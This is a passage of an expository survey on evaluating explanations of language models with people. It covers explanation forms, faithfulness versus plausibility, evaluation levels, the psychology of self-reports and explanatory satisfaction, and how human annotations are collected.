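# Evaluating explanations of language models with people: human-annotated explanations and human-subject studies

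## What is being evaluated, and how to choose an evaluation

An explanation accompanies a language model's output and is meant to show why the model produced it. It might be a marking on the input or a few sentences of text. Language models learn statistical patterns from large bodies of text, and people use them to sort documents, check claims and advise on decisions. Computing a single answer involves millions or billions of numbers that people can't interpret directly, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods that turn part of that computation into a form people can follow.

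Judging whether such an explanation is good is a separate task, and people can contribute to it in two ways. They can write their own explanations, which researchers then use as a standard for the model's, or they can take part in experiments, where researchers observe what they do with the model's explanations. Experiments cost far more, but they support conclusions that a comparison with human-written explanations cannot. To choose between the two, researchers need to know what form the explanation takes, which property of it matters, and who will use it for what purpose.

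### One output, five explanations

Take a classifier, a model that gives each text one label from a fixed set, and let it sort film reviews into "positive" and "negative". It receives the sentence "The plot is thin and the first hour drags, but the two leads are wonderful and I left the cinema smiling", and its output is "positive". Four explanations could accompany that output:

- a highlight: "wonderful" and "smiling" appear in colour;
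- a free-text explanation: "The reviewer complains about the story but loved the acting and enjoyed the film";
- a counterfactual edit: if "wonderful" became "wooden", the output would be "negative";
- a similar training example: "Silly story, superb cast, go and see it", which carries the label "positive" in the training data.

To produce highlights, which many papers call rationales, a method usually gives every token (a word or a piece of one) a score for its importance to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes families of such methods, and the easiest to picture works by deletion. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.91 for the full sentence and 0.60 without "wonderful". The word then scores 0.31, and the highest-scoring words are highlighted. Scores for single words miss how words act together. In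 this review, "but" matters a great deal, though only in combination with what follows it, so some methods score pairs of words or whole spans instead.

A free-text explanation can use words that are not in the input. It can come from a separate component trained on explanations that people wrote, or from a language model explaining its own output, which makes it a self-explanation. Counterfactual edits are easier to check than the other forms, because anyone with access to the classifier can run the edited sentence and see whether the label changes. A training example works by analogy and leaves the reader to spot the resemblance. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations* (Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues, 2022), a conference tutorial, separates local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. Word scores and counterfactual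 edits are local. The tutorial classes prototypes, examples that stand for a whole category, as global, though a neighbour retrieved for one review serves as a local explanation.

Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is now a common form of explanation from language models. For the film review, a model might write, "The opening criticises plot and pace. The word 'but' turns the sentence, and the praise comes last. Overall the writer liked the film," and then give the label. Unlike a justification written after the answer, reasoning text can influence the answer because the model produces it first, but the order alone does not guarantee that it does.

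The same explanation can also be presented in different ways, which affects what an experiment measures. Boyd-Graber and colleagues mention the colour mapping, whether the explanation appears with every prediction or only on demand, and whether it is static or interactive. If participants have to press a button to see a highlight, some may never see it, so the average result depends on how many people look as well as how much the highlight helps them. Graded shading shows the scores behind a highlight, while a single colour shows only which words passed a cut-off. If participants can type their own edits and watch the label change, they learn from the classifier itself, and a good result can no longer be attributed to the edit that the method chose. Comparing two explanation methods therefore requires presenting both in the same way.

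### Plausible, faithful, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people (or, where researchers have human explanations to compare it with, how closely it matches them). Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Sun treats usefulness, which he calls utility, as a separate dimension that measures whether the explanation helps its user reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision.

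An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose a second classifier also labels the film review "positive", but does so because it relies on the word "cinema", which occurred mostly in favourable reviews in its training data. The free-text explanation about the acting is still plausible, but it is unfaithful to this classifier. A highlight on "cinema" alone would be faithful, but most readers would find it absurd. It would be very useful to a developer, who could repair the data, but of no use to someone deciding what to watch. For the original classifier, the highlight on "wonderful" and "smiling" may be both faithful and plausible and still help nobody, since any reader can label that sentence correctly in a few seconds.

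Explanations can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon find the explanations that colour words more convincing, trust those outputs, and make better decisions, even though the coloured tokens have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance in this way.

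Jacovi and Goldberg draw strict rules from this. Neither better performance by users nor a favourable human judgement of the explanation is evidence of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. A test of faithfulness should also not rely on human labels, because an explanation of a wrong output has to be as faithful as an explanation of a right one. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing explanation that does not reflect the model may be worse for the defendant than no explanation.

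The rules do not exclude people entirely. Jacovi and Goldberg's survey of faithfulness tests includes one in which participants see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. Researchers then compare the predictions with the actual output rather than asking participants for their opinion of the explanation.

Faithfulness matters more for some uses than for others. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, argue that it is usually necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can be correct but too coarse to give any insight. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model's computation and will deviate from it somewhere.

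### With people, without them, or with their stored answers

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving people. For a highlight, the measure might be the number of words in it, or how much the classifier's output changes when those words are removed. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the measure. They also accept it when a method is not yet mature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

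Human-grounded evaluation puts people to a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs:

- participants see two explanations of the output and choose the better one;
- participants see the film review and the highlight and predict the classifier's label, whether or not that label is right (forward simulation);
- participants see the review, the explanation and the label, and say what would have to change for the classifier to give a different label (counterfactual simulation).

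Lay people can do these tasks, so researchers can recruit more participants for less money. This level of evaluation suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure.

In application-grounded evaluation, realistic users do the task that the explanation is meant to support. For example, doctors diagnose patients, or a shortened set of cases if they have little time. For the film classifier, the editors of a review site might correct its automatic labels, with and without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline that researchers easily forget, which is how much explanations from another person would have helped the same users. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it tests the objective the system was built for, but that evidence is also the hardest to get.

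Their rule for choosing among the levels is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." If the claim is that a method helps doctors, the evaluation should involve doctors, or at least people doing a closely related task. If the claim is a better algorithm for finding short highlights, the evaluation doesn't need participants, provided that others have already tested the definition of interpretability it uses.

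Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" for the formal measures used at the level of evaluation without people, whereas later writers often use "proxy task" for a simplified task that participants do in place of the real one, especially predicting a model's output. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, insist that such prediction tasks, which are common in language research, are human-grounded and not application-grounded, because explanations can affect prediction and real decisions differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim had foreseen this problem and proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to work out which simple tests can stand in for which real tasks. They also admitted that filling the table would be expensive,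 because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

Boyd-Graber and colleagues instead divide evaluations into human-subject studies and comparisons with human-annotated explanations. Human-subject studies include both of the levels at which people participate. Comparison with annotations is harder to classify, because people produce the annotations but do not take part when a developer later scores a new model against them. In the film review example, annotators read the review, decided that "positive" was the correct label, and marked "wonderful" and "smiling" as the reasons. They were explaining the correct label, not the output of any model.

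The scoring is functionally-grounded by Doshi-Velez and Kim's criterion, with agreement as its formal measure. Boyd-Graber and colleagues can still reasonably call it human-centred, because the standard comes from people. Like any formal measure, agreement with annotators needs prior evidence that explanations with higher scores serve people better, and a high score does not provide that evidence. Boyd-Graber and colleagues also question whether human explanations are a valid standard for a model at all, because people and models may reach the same label in different ways.

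Tan's *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions* distinguishes two kinds of task, which helps determine when it makes sense to compare a model's explanations with human annotations. In emulation tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, people know the right answer and the model learns to reproduce it. In discovery tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, the labels come from events in the world, and people may not know them. In an experiment by Tan and Vivian Lai, participants without any assistance judged such reviews correctly 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. There would be little point in asking those participants to mark the words that show a review to be fake and then evaluating a model against their marks. Tan notes that many high-stakes decisions are discovery tasks, and for those the natural question is whether the explanation improves the decision.

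### How often researchers test with people

Few explainable AI papers test their explanations with people on any count, although the counts differ a great deal. The most quoted figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database for papers whose title or abstract had a word like "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning", or contained "XAI", and found 18,254. They then kept the 253 whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" directly before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these. Sixteen were off topic, 109 reported no test with people, and 128 reported one, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. Papers that only compared their explanations with human-annotated data were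 counted as having no human validation.

The figure is best treated as a lower bound. Nobody opened the roughly 18,000 papers that failed the second search, and the search terms do not include "user study", probably the most common name for what Suh and colleagues were looking for. They reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. Other counts are higher. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. However, they checked only 25 sampled answers against a human reader, who agreed with the language model on 88% of them. They also left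 out the human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. Between a tenth and a fifth seems a fair guess for the main AI conferences.

Some tests with people provide little evidence. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with such a test, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or to choose between it and a plainly worse alternative. Evaluation outside the journals looks similarly limited. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Of these, 11.8% had run a user study, 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and 44.1% said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

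### From the user to the test

Boyd-Graber and colleagues recommend first deciding who an explanation is for and what purpose it serves, then choosing the task, measure and participants accordingly. Much published work instead starts with a convenient dataset.

The first step in choosing an evaluation is to identify who will use the explanation. Tan lists developers, who debug models; decision makers, who want assistance; people affected by a decision, who may want to appeal it; regulators, who audit; and researchers, who seek scientific understanding. These pairings of user and purpose are only typical. A developer may also audit, and a doctor may wonder whether a model is biased, so the purpose needs to be specified separately from the user.

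*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed scheme for classifying the purposes of explanations, with six usage contexts. In model improvement, a developer looks for faults. Capability assessment means learning what a system can and cannot do, for instance when starting to use it. Decision support concerns individual cases, and adapting control means adjusting a system to work better with one's own data or preferences. In domain learning, people use the model to learn about the subject itself, and in model auditing they check it against legal or other requirements. Contesting a decision is not among the six, though Liao and colleagues cite an earlier typology that includes it.

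They then asked which qualities of an explanation matter in each context. Thirty-five experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience rated twelve criteria from 1 to 5. Faithfulness had the highest average across both groups (4.31) and led clearly in auditing (4.66). In capability assessment it averaged 4.10, behind ease of understanding, honesty about the explanation's own limits, and communication of the model's uncertainty, which all averaged 4.24. In decision support, communication of uncertainty was rated highest (4.31). For model improvement, which only the experts rated, faithfulness ranked first and stability (similar explanations for similar cases) second. The two groups disagreed on some criteria, such as tailoring explanations to the user, which crowd workers rated 3.88 on average and experts 3.14.

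These are opinions from small samples about imagined situations, and most of the differences are fractions of a point, so the exact order deserves little weight. Two results still help in choosing an evaluation. Coherence, the fit between an explanation and what the user already knows, ranked tenth of the twelve criteria, although it is the closest to what a comparison with human explanations measures. Uncertainty ranked high in nearly every situation, but Liao and colleagues point out that the popular test of whether people can predict a model's output does not measure it. For decision support, they would rather ask participants whether a given output is uncertain and check their answers.

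An evaluation also needs a task, and the film review is a poor choice for most purposes. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues require a task to have a real application, to use inputs that a system could actually receive, and to be one that people find laborious or do badly. They reject one popular fact-checking dataset because each claim comes with a professional report on it, which would not exist for a new claim. They also reject short product reviews, some averaging 15 words, because people read the sentiment correctly without help and don't rely on the model. Of 53 English datasets for research on explanations of language models, 17 met all three requirements. Only four of those also involved more than a low risk and had no quality problems. One of the four is a set of confidentiality agreements in which people check whether a legal claim holds.

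The model must also be good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that nobody needs to check it. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained a newer model on the confidentiality agreements and raised its average score on claims that a contract supports or contradicts from 59.6 to 84.1 out of 100, which was high enough for pairing people with it to make sense. On a task about medical evidence, the model was still too weak. These results come from a 2022 model, so anyone planning a study now has to measure again with a current one, which may be too good at the task to need checking.

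Participants follow from the user. Where the real users are scarce, lay people can stand in if the task needs no special knowledge, but the conclusion then shrinks to match. Comparison with human-annotated explanations keeps a place in the scheme too, where the purpose is to point readers to the evidence for a label that people can establish for themselves. Put together, the users, contexts and task requirements suggest pairings like these:

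| Purpose | User | Task | Main measure | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developer | Find a fault that researchers planted in the model | Faults found and time taken, after a separate test of faithfulness | Developers |
| Decision support | Person who decides | Decide hard, realistic cases with the model's output and confidence, with and without the explanation | Accuracy of the decisions | Practitioners, or lay people if the task needs no expertise |
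| Calibrating trust | New or regular user | Judge whether each output is likely to be right | Match between these judgements and the model's actual errors | Intended users |
| Contesting a decision | Person whom the decision affects | Decide whether to challenge an output, and on what ground | Wrong outputs challenged, right ones left alone | People in that position |
| Auditing | Regulator or outside examiner | Check whether the model uses a forbidden factor | Violations found and false alarms, after a separate test of faithfulness | Auditors |
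| Pointing to evidence for a known label | Reader of long texts | None beyond the original annotation | Agreement with human-annotated highlights | Annotators, once |

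## What psychology says about the explanations people give and accept

Researchers who compare a model's explanations with human ones, or ask participants whether an explanation is good, assume that people can say what supports a label and can recognize a good explanation. Psychologists have studied both abilities for decades, mostly without machines in mind, and have found that people make fairly predictable mistakes in both.

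### What people put in and leave out

Almost every event has more causes than anyone could list. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) uses the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the effect, though a different set could have produced it too. For example, a dropped cigarette burns down a barn only if the straw is dry and nobody stamps it out, and lightning could have burnt the same barn. Heck concludes that explanations are always incomplete, because a complete one would have to cover all of this. In practice, people explaining the fire mention only the cigarette.

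Explanations of text leave things out in the same way. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) gives a careful explanation for a fact-checking example. The claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the evidence includes the sentence "It was released on July 1, 1997". Tan explains that "it" refers to the album and that the date modifies "released". Few annotators would write as much, yet readers still fill gaps in this explanation without noticing. Tan points out that it does not define "year", establish that 1997 is one, or state the rules of logic it relies on.

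People choose what to mention in an explanation according to the alternative they have in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that why-questions often have the form "why this rather than that?", and that a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case that didn't. The film review from the previous section, for example, complains about the plot and then, after "but", turns to praise. If asked why it is positive rather than negative, most people would point to "wonderful" and "smiling". If the question is why it is positive rather than mixed, "but" and the order of the clauses make a better answer, since a mixed review could also contain "wonderful". Both answers are correct. Boyd-Graber and colleagues say that effective explanations identify a difference maker, which is often a cause.

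The purpose of an explanation also matters. Tan adapts a classification by Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies explanation, in which one kind of answer to a why-question gives a goal. For example, "so that a classifier can learn from it" is a true answer to "Why does this review carry the label 'positive'?", but it contains no information about the review's words. Annotators rarely answer like this because they guess what the researcher wants to know. In a 2019 survey that introduced many AI researchers to this literature, the computer scientist Tim Miller stressed that explanation is social and that people fit an explanation to what they think the listener already knows and wants. A developer and a cinema-goer who ask about the review should therefore get different answers from the same well-informed person.

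### Reasons for one's own choices

The explainers discussed so far knew the full explanation and gave part of it, but people explaining their own judgements may not know what caused them at all. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected the evidence for this and added a series of small experiments.

In one study, passers-by at a shop took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They saw four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked why, none of the 52 participants mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked about it directly.

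In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Across eight such questions, memorising the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had. To check whether these students really knew, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. They based this estimate on how many more target answers these students gave than a group that had not seen the pair. For example, if 20 of 100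 students who saw the pair say "Tide" and 10 of 100 who did not see it say the same, the estimate is 10 people, and 10 reports would give a ratio of 100%. The ratios for the eight questions ran from 0 to 244%, because nobody reported an influence on some questions and far more people reported one on others than had probably been influenced.

People also report influences that were not there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene (under a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale), but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

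Nisbett and Wilson argue that people make these errors because they report what would plausibly cause such a judgement, rather than remembering how they reached it. Their best evidence comes from outsiders' predictions. Students who had not read the crib description predicted that it would increase the impact, and their answers followed almost the same pattern as those of students who had read it and reported that it did. The researchers also described the word experiment to other people and asked them to guess which cues would work. These guesses correlated with the participants' own reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. If an outsider who knows only the set-up gives the same reasons as the person who made the judgement, there is little reason to think that the person has special knowledge of how they made it.

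The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson list. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right about themselves. If a cue raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who said it would have said it anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" could be the true reason. Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found signs that participants did have some access to theirs. The experiments do not show that introspection is worthless, and Nisbett and Wilson did not quite conclude that. On their account, people report accurately when the real influence is noticeable and is something everyone expects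 to have an effect. The word "wonderful" in a film review meets both conditions, while a review's position in a long list of reviews meets neither.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate how well they could explain things outside themselves. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, tried a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national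 capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta), so general overconfidence does not account for all of it.

This result has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, extended the research to children, testing 48 in each of three school grades.

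It is less clear what the fall in ratings means. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Failing to explain a zipper may therefore make people more modest about their knowledge in general, as well as showing them the gaps in what they know about zippers. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggested that the ratings before and after the attempt to explain may measure different kinds of knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a version of that idea, in which people who hear "how does this work?" may answer the easier question of whether they can operate the thing. Someone who can do up a zipper has some reason to give a high rating at first, and lowers it on learning that the question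 was about how the teeth and slider work.

All of these accounts agree that the ability to use something is a poor predictor of the ability to explain it. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) adds that people still manage well because they have rough expectations about how things work and rely on others to know the details. As a result, many of their explanations end after a sentence or two.

### What an annotator's explanation records

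An annotator who labels a review and then explains the label is both reporting on their own judgement and describing a mechanism (how words add up to a sentiment) that they use fluently but may never have thought about. Tan compares this to how most drivers can predict that their car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why. Similarly, reliable labels are not evidence that the annotators' explanations are reliable.

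The reason an annotator gives may not be what led them to the label. An annotator might lean towards "positive" because the previous ten reviews were scathing, then mark "wonderful" because it looks like a reason for "positive". In most reviews this does no harm, since the word would justify the label whatever caused it. It does more harm when the real influence is one people would rather not have. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences that came from a candidate's race. A dataset of explanations for such decisions would contain respectable reasons instead of the real one, and a model that reproduced them would score well.

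However, researchers can reduce the problem by asking annotators about the text instead of their own thinking. An answer to "Why did you choose this label?" is a report on a mental process, while a second person can check an answer to "Which words in this text support the label?" Nisbett and Wilson's results give strong reason to doubt answers to the first question, but much less reason to doubt answers to the second. Their comparison with outsiders also suggests that the annotations contain a widely shared view of what ought to count as a reason, which makes them a reasonable standard for plausibility. Agreement among several annotators does not prove that any of them has reported the cause of their own label, because people who share a theory will agree even when the theory is wrong.

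Two explanations can differ without either being bad. One annotator may mark "wonderful" and "smiling" to explain why a text is positive rather than negative, while another marks "but" and everything after it to explain why the text is positive rather than mixed. Both have marked words that make a real difference to the label. Annotators also disagree for other reasons, including carelessness, but some of their disagreement is legitimate, and no amount of training would remove it. Researchers who want everyone to answer the same question have to name the contrast and the purpose in the instructions.

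### Satisfaction without information

In Molière's last play, a chorus applauds a medical candidate for explaining that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue". *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether ordinary readers also find such labels satisfying. On a crowdsourcing site, 160 people each read about someone's odd behaviour. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly tells him to. Half the participants read that Randy had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read the same explanation with an invented name for the tendency, "Depathapy". On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their satisfaction with the explanation at 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it.

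Giffin and colleagues then tested why the name helped. In a second experiment with another 160 people, the unnamed version said that Randy had "a condition" defined by the tendency, which should already suggest something that doctors recognise. The version with the name still scored higher, at 4.39 against 3.58. In a third experiment, both versions said that the condition causes the tendency, and the advantage of the name disappeared. (The paper prints a mean of 3.74 for the unnamed version here, but its test statistics fit a mean of about 4.3, so the printed figure is probably an error.) Giffin and colleagues conclude that people treat a name as a sign of an underlying cause, which would explain why the name adds nothing when the text already states that there is one.

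The name also changed what people believed about the world. In the first experiment, participants who saw it were more inclined to think that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause (4.21 against 3.73) and thought it more likely that another person with the tendency would behave as Randy did (5.31 against 4.29). They also blamed Randy less. The invented word was the only thing in the text that supported these judgments. But the evidence is narrow, because every story was about strange human behaviour and all the participants were American crowd workers. A name might have no effect if nobody would attribute the tendency to an inner cause.

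Hemmatian and Sloman, in *Explaining without Information*, found that it also matters whether a community commonly uses the label. Participants rated explanations with uncommon labels as less comprehensive and less natural, regardless of what information about causes or features the explanations contained, and even when the label merely named the thing to be explained. The effect appeared again when groups of expert discoverers had coined the uncommon label. The number of people who use a word affected how good the explanation seemed, though it is no evidence about why Randy took the painting. Because the effect didn't depend on whether the label gave participants causal information, it suggests a second source of satisfaction besides the one Giffin and colleagues found.

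In the best-known experiment of this kind, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people explanations, some of them circular, of psychological findings. One finding was the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know, which restates the finding. As Giffin and colleagues recount, some participants also read that the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge. Experts judged this addition superfluous. It made the explanation more satisfying to novices but not to experts.

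Later experiments confirmed that irrelevant content can make an explanation more satisfying, but they cast doubt on the claim that neuroscience has a unique power to mislead. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), 255 participants compared good and bad explanations side by side. They usually picked the good one, but had trouble when the bad one mentioned neuroscience and the good one did not. A further study with 159 participants found that any reference to the brain had the same effect, even without technical vocabulary. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) raise the possibility that people prefer reductive explanations, which account for something in terms of a more basic science. Giffin and colleagues cite earlier work by the same three researchers that found this preference across the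 sciences, and found it strongest when the explanation was otherwise poor.

Evaluators can't assume that a reader who is satisfied with an explanation has learned from it. Suppose a language model labels the film review "positive" and explains that "the text displays positive sentiment polarity". This repeats the output using a technical term common among researchers. The explanation has the features that made empty explanations attractive in these experiments, but none of the experiments involved explanations of a classifier, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be. If participants rate this explanation above "the text is positive", the higher rating is not evidence that they understand the classifier better.

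Asking participants what impressed them would not solve this, for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson gave. In another of their experiments, which is especially relevant to studies with rating scales, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. Most students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected those ratings, and claimed that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Similarly, someone who is pleased with a model's answer could rate its explanation as clearer and more complete, and sincerely say that they liked the answer because the explanation was clear.

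### Explanations and new cases

If a good explanation must do more than satisfy people, one other benefit it could offer is understanding. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, found that people are more likely to call an utterance an explanation when it causes the listener to understand. Understanding can be tested, because someone who understands why something happened should know something about what will happen next time.

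Thomas Blanchard, Nadya Vasilyeva and Lombrozo develop this idea in *Stability, breadth and guidance* (2018), which distinguishes two merits of the generalisations that explanations use. A generalisation has breadth if it holds in a wide range of circumstances. It offers guidance if people can learn from it which circumstances it depends on, and so when to apply it. The second classifier from the previous section, which relied on the word "cinema", shows the difference. "This classifier calls reviews positive" might be true of most reviews the classifier receives, which makes it fairly broad, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the exceptions. "This classifier calls a review positive if it contains 'cinema'" offers guidance, because people can check a review for that word.

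Research on learning also suggests that explaining helps people generalise to new cases. Lombrozo proposed in 2012 that explaining something typically means treating it as an instance of a pattern. If so, people who try to explain should look harder for patterns, and experiments support this. Adults asked to explain why items belonged to an unfamiliar category were more likely to discover the broad pattern behind the category and extend it to new items. Young children asked to explain also favour broad patterns. Because explaining directs people towards generalisations, it does not improve every kind of learning. These experiments tested people who produced explanations, so they do not show that reading someone else's explanation has the same effect. That probably depends on whether the reader does anything with it.

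This is a strong reason to test participants on cases they have not seen. Suppose two groups see the review and the output "positive" from the classifier that relies on "cinema". One group reads that the reviewer loved the acting, and the other sees "cinema" highlighted. The first group will very likely be more satisfied with its explanation. Both groups then predict the output for a new review, "A dreary evening at the cinema". The first group will have good reason to predict "negative", which is wrong, while the highlight gives the second group reason to predict "positive". Satisfaction ratings would therefore favour the misleading explanation, even though the highlight is more useful for predicting the classifier's output on the new review.

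The experiments above suggest some precautions. Researchers should check participants' predictions against the model's behavior, because an explanation can change people's expectations without improving them. "Depathapy" made people more confident, without evidence, about how others would behave. The test also needs a group that sees no explanation, because people can predict a classifier's output correctly in many cases from common sense alone. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders gave the same answers as the participants because both groups started from the same theories. Finally, some of the new cases should break the pattern the explanation suggests, since people looking for a broad rule are liable to apply it too widely.

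### Whether satisfaction is worth anything

Outside the laboratory, however, satisfaction may be a decent cue to understanding. Conditions usually get names because somebody found that certain things go together, and a term becomes common partly because people have found it useful. Giffin and colleagues point out that even the dormitive virtue was less empty than Molière made it look, because the medieval scholars he was mocking believed that such terms referred to real powers inside a substance. Nobody can check most mechanisms personally, so it makes sense to feel reassured by signs that someone else has. The feeling is also useful when people are wrong about the details, because those who enjoy making sense of things, and are bothered when they can't, will keep asking questions.

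The experiments partly support this reply. Participants who compared explanations side by side usually chose the better one. Experts resisted the irrelevant neuroscience, which suggests that satisfaction follows quality more closely in people who know the subject. But a name or a technical term is good evidence of a known cause only if people seldom use such terms without one. A language model can produce these terms whether or not anyone has found a cause, and a developer who selects explanations by their ratings will favour those that sound best, so the terms become much weaker evidence.

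A reader who is satisfied with an explanation has less reason to look further than one who is still puzzled. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that this may affect scientists as well as lay people. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, because people may believe they know whatever they can quickly look up. An explanation that leaves a doctor slightly dissatisfied, so that they check the scan again, may do more good than one that fully satisfies them.

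Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people may ignore explanations they dislike, even accurate ones. Ratings are more informative when the explanations being compared match in length, vocabulary and use of technical names, since these can't then account for the preference. But ratings can't replace a test of understanding. When the two conflict, an evaluator who wants to know whether people learned something about the model should rely on how they did on the new cases.

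## Collecting explanations from human annotators

An evaluator can compare a model's explanations with human ones by collecting new annotations or reusing an existing dataset. Either way, the meaning of a highlight depends on what the researchers asked annotators to mark, whose label the annotators were explaining, and how the researchers handled disagreements between annotators.

### Choosing the form

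Annotators can mark parts of the input, write sentences, or fill in a structure such as a list of reasoning steps. Tan classifies these explanations by the information they contain. Evidence is the part of the input that bears on the label. A proximal mechanism describes at least the last few steps by which the input leads to the label, as in the explanation of when *No Way Out* was released. A procedure is a rule that someone else could apply. In Tan's example, the task is to judge whether two people in a sentence are married, and the explanation is that the words "and his wife" appear between their names. A programmer could turn this rule into working code much more easily than a remark about what "it" refers to.

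Highlights contain only evidence. Tan argues that they don't really explain anything, because they don't show how the marked words lead to the label. Highlights also can't show that something is missing. Annotators can mark the insult that makes a comment a personal attack, but they have nothing to mark in a harmless comment.

Free text can describe a mechanism or point out an absence, but annotators often do neither. In one of Tan's examples, "Several bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching" obviously implies "The bikers are on a stone road", yet the annotator explained that the presence of spectators implies a bike competition. Structured formats leave less room for this. Naoya Inoue and colleagues, whose 2020 instructions Tan reprints, had annotators write each reasoning step as a short sentence with a subject, a verb and an object. This format works for questions that require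 a chain of facts, but it would be awkward for a film review.

### What researchers asked for

In 2007, Omar Zaidan and colleagues collected highlights on film reviews to help train classifiers. According to the instructions in Tan's appendix, annotators justified a positive label by marking the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film. They had to mark enough to be convincing but didn't need to mark everything, and they could skim plot summaries.

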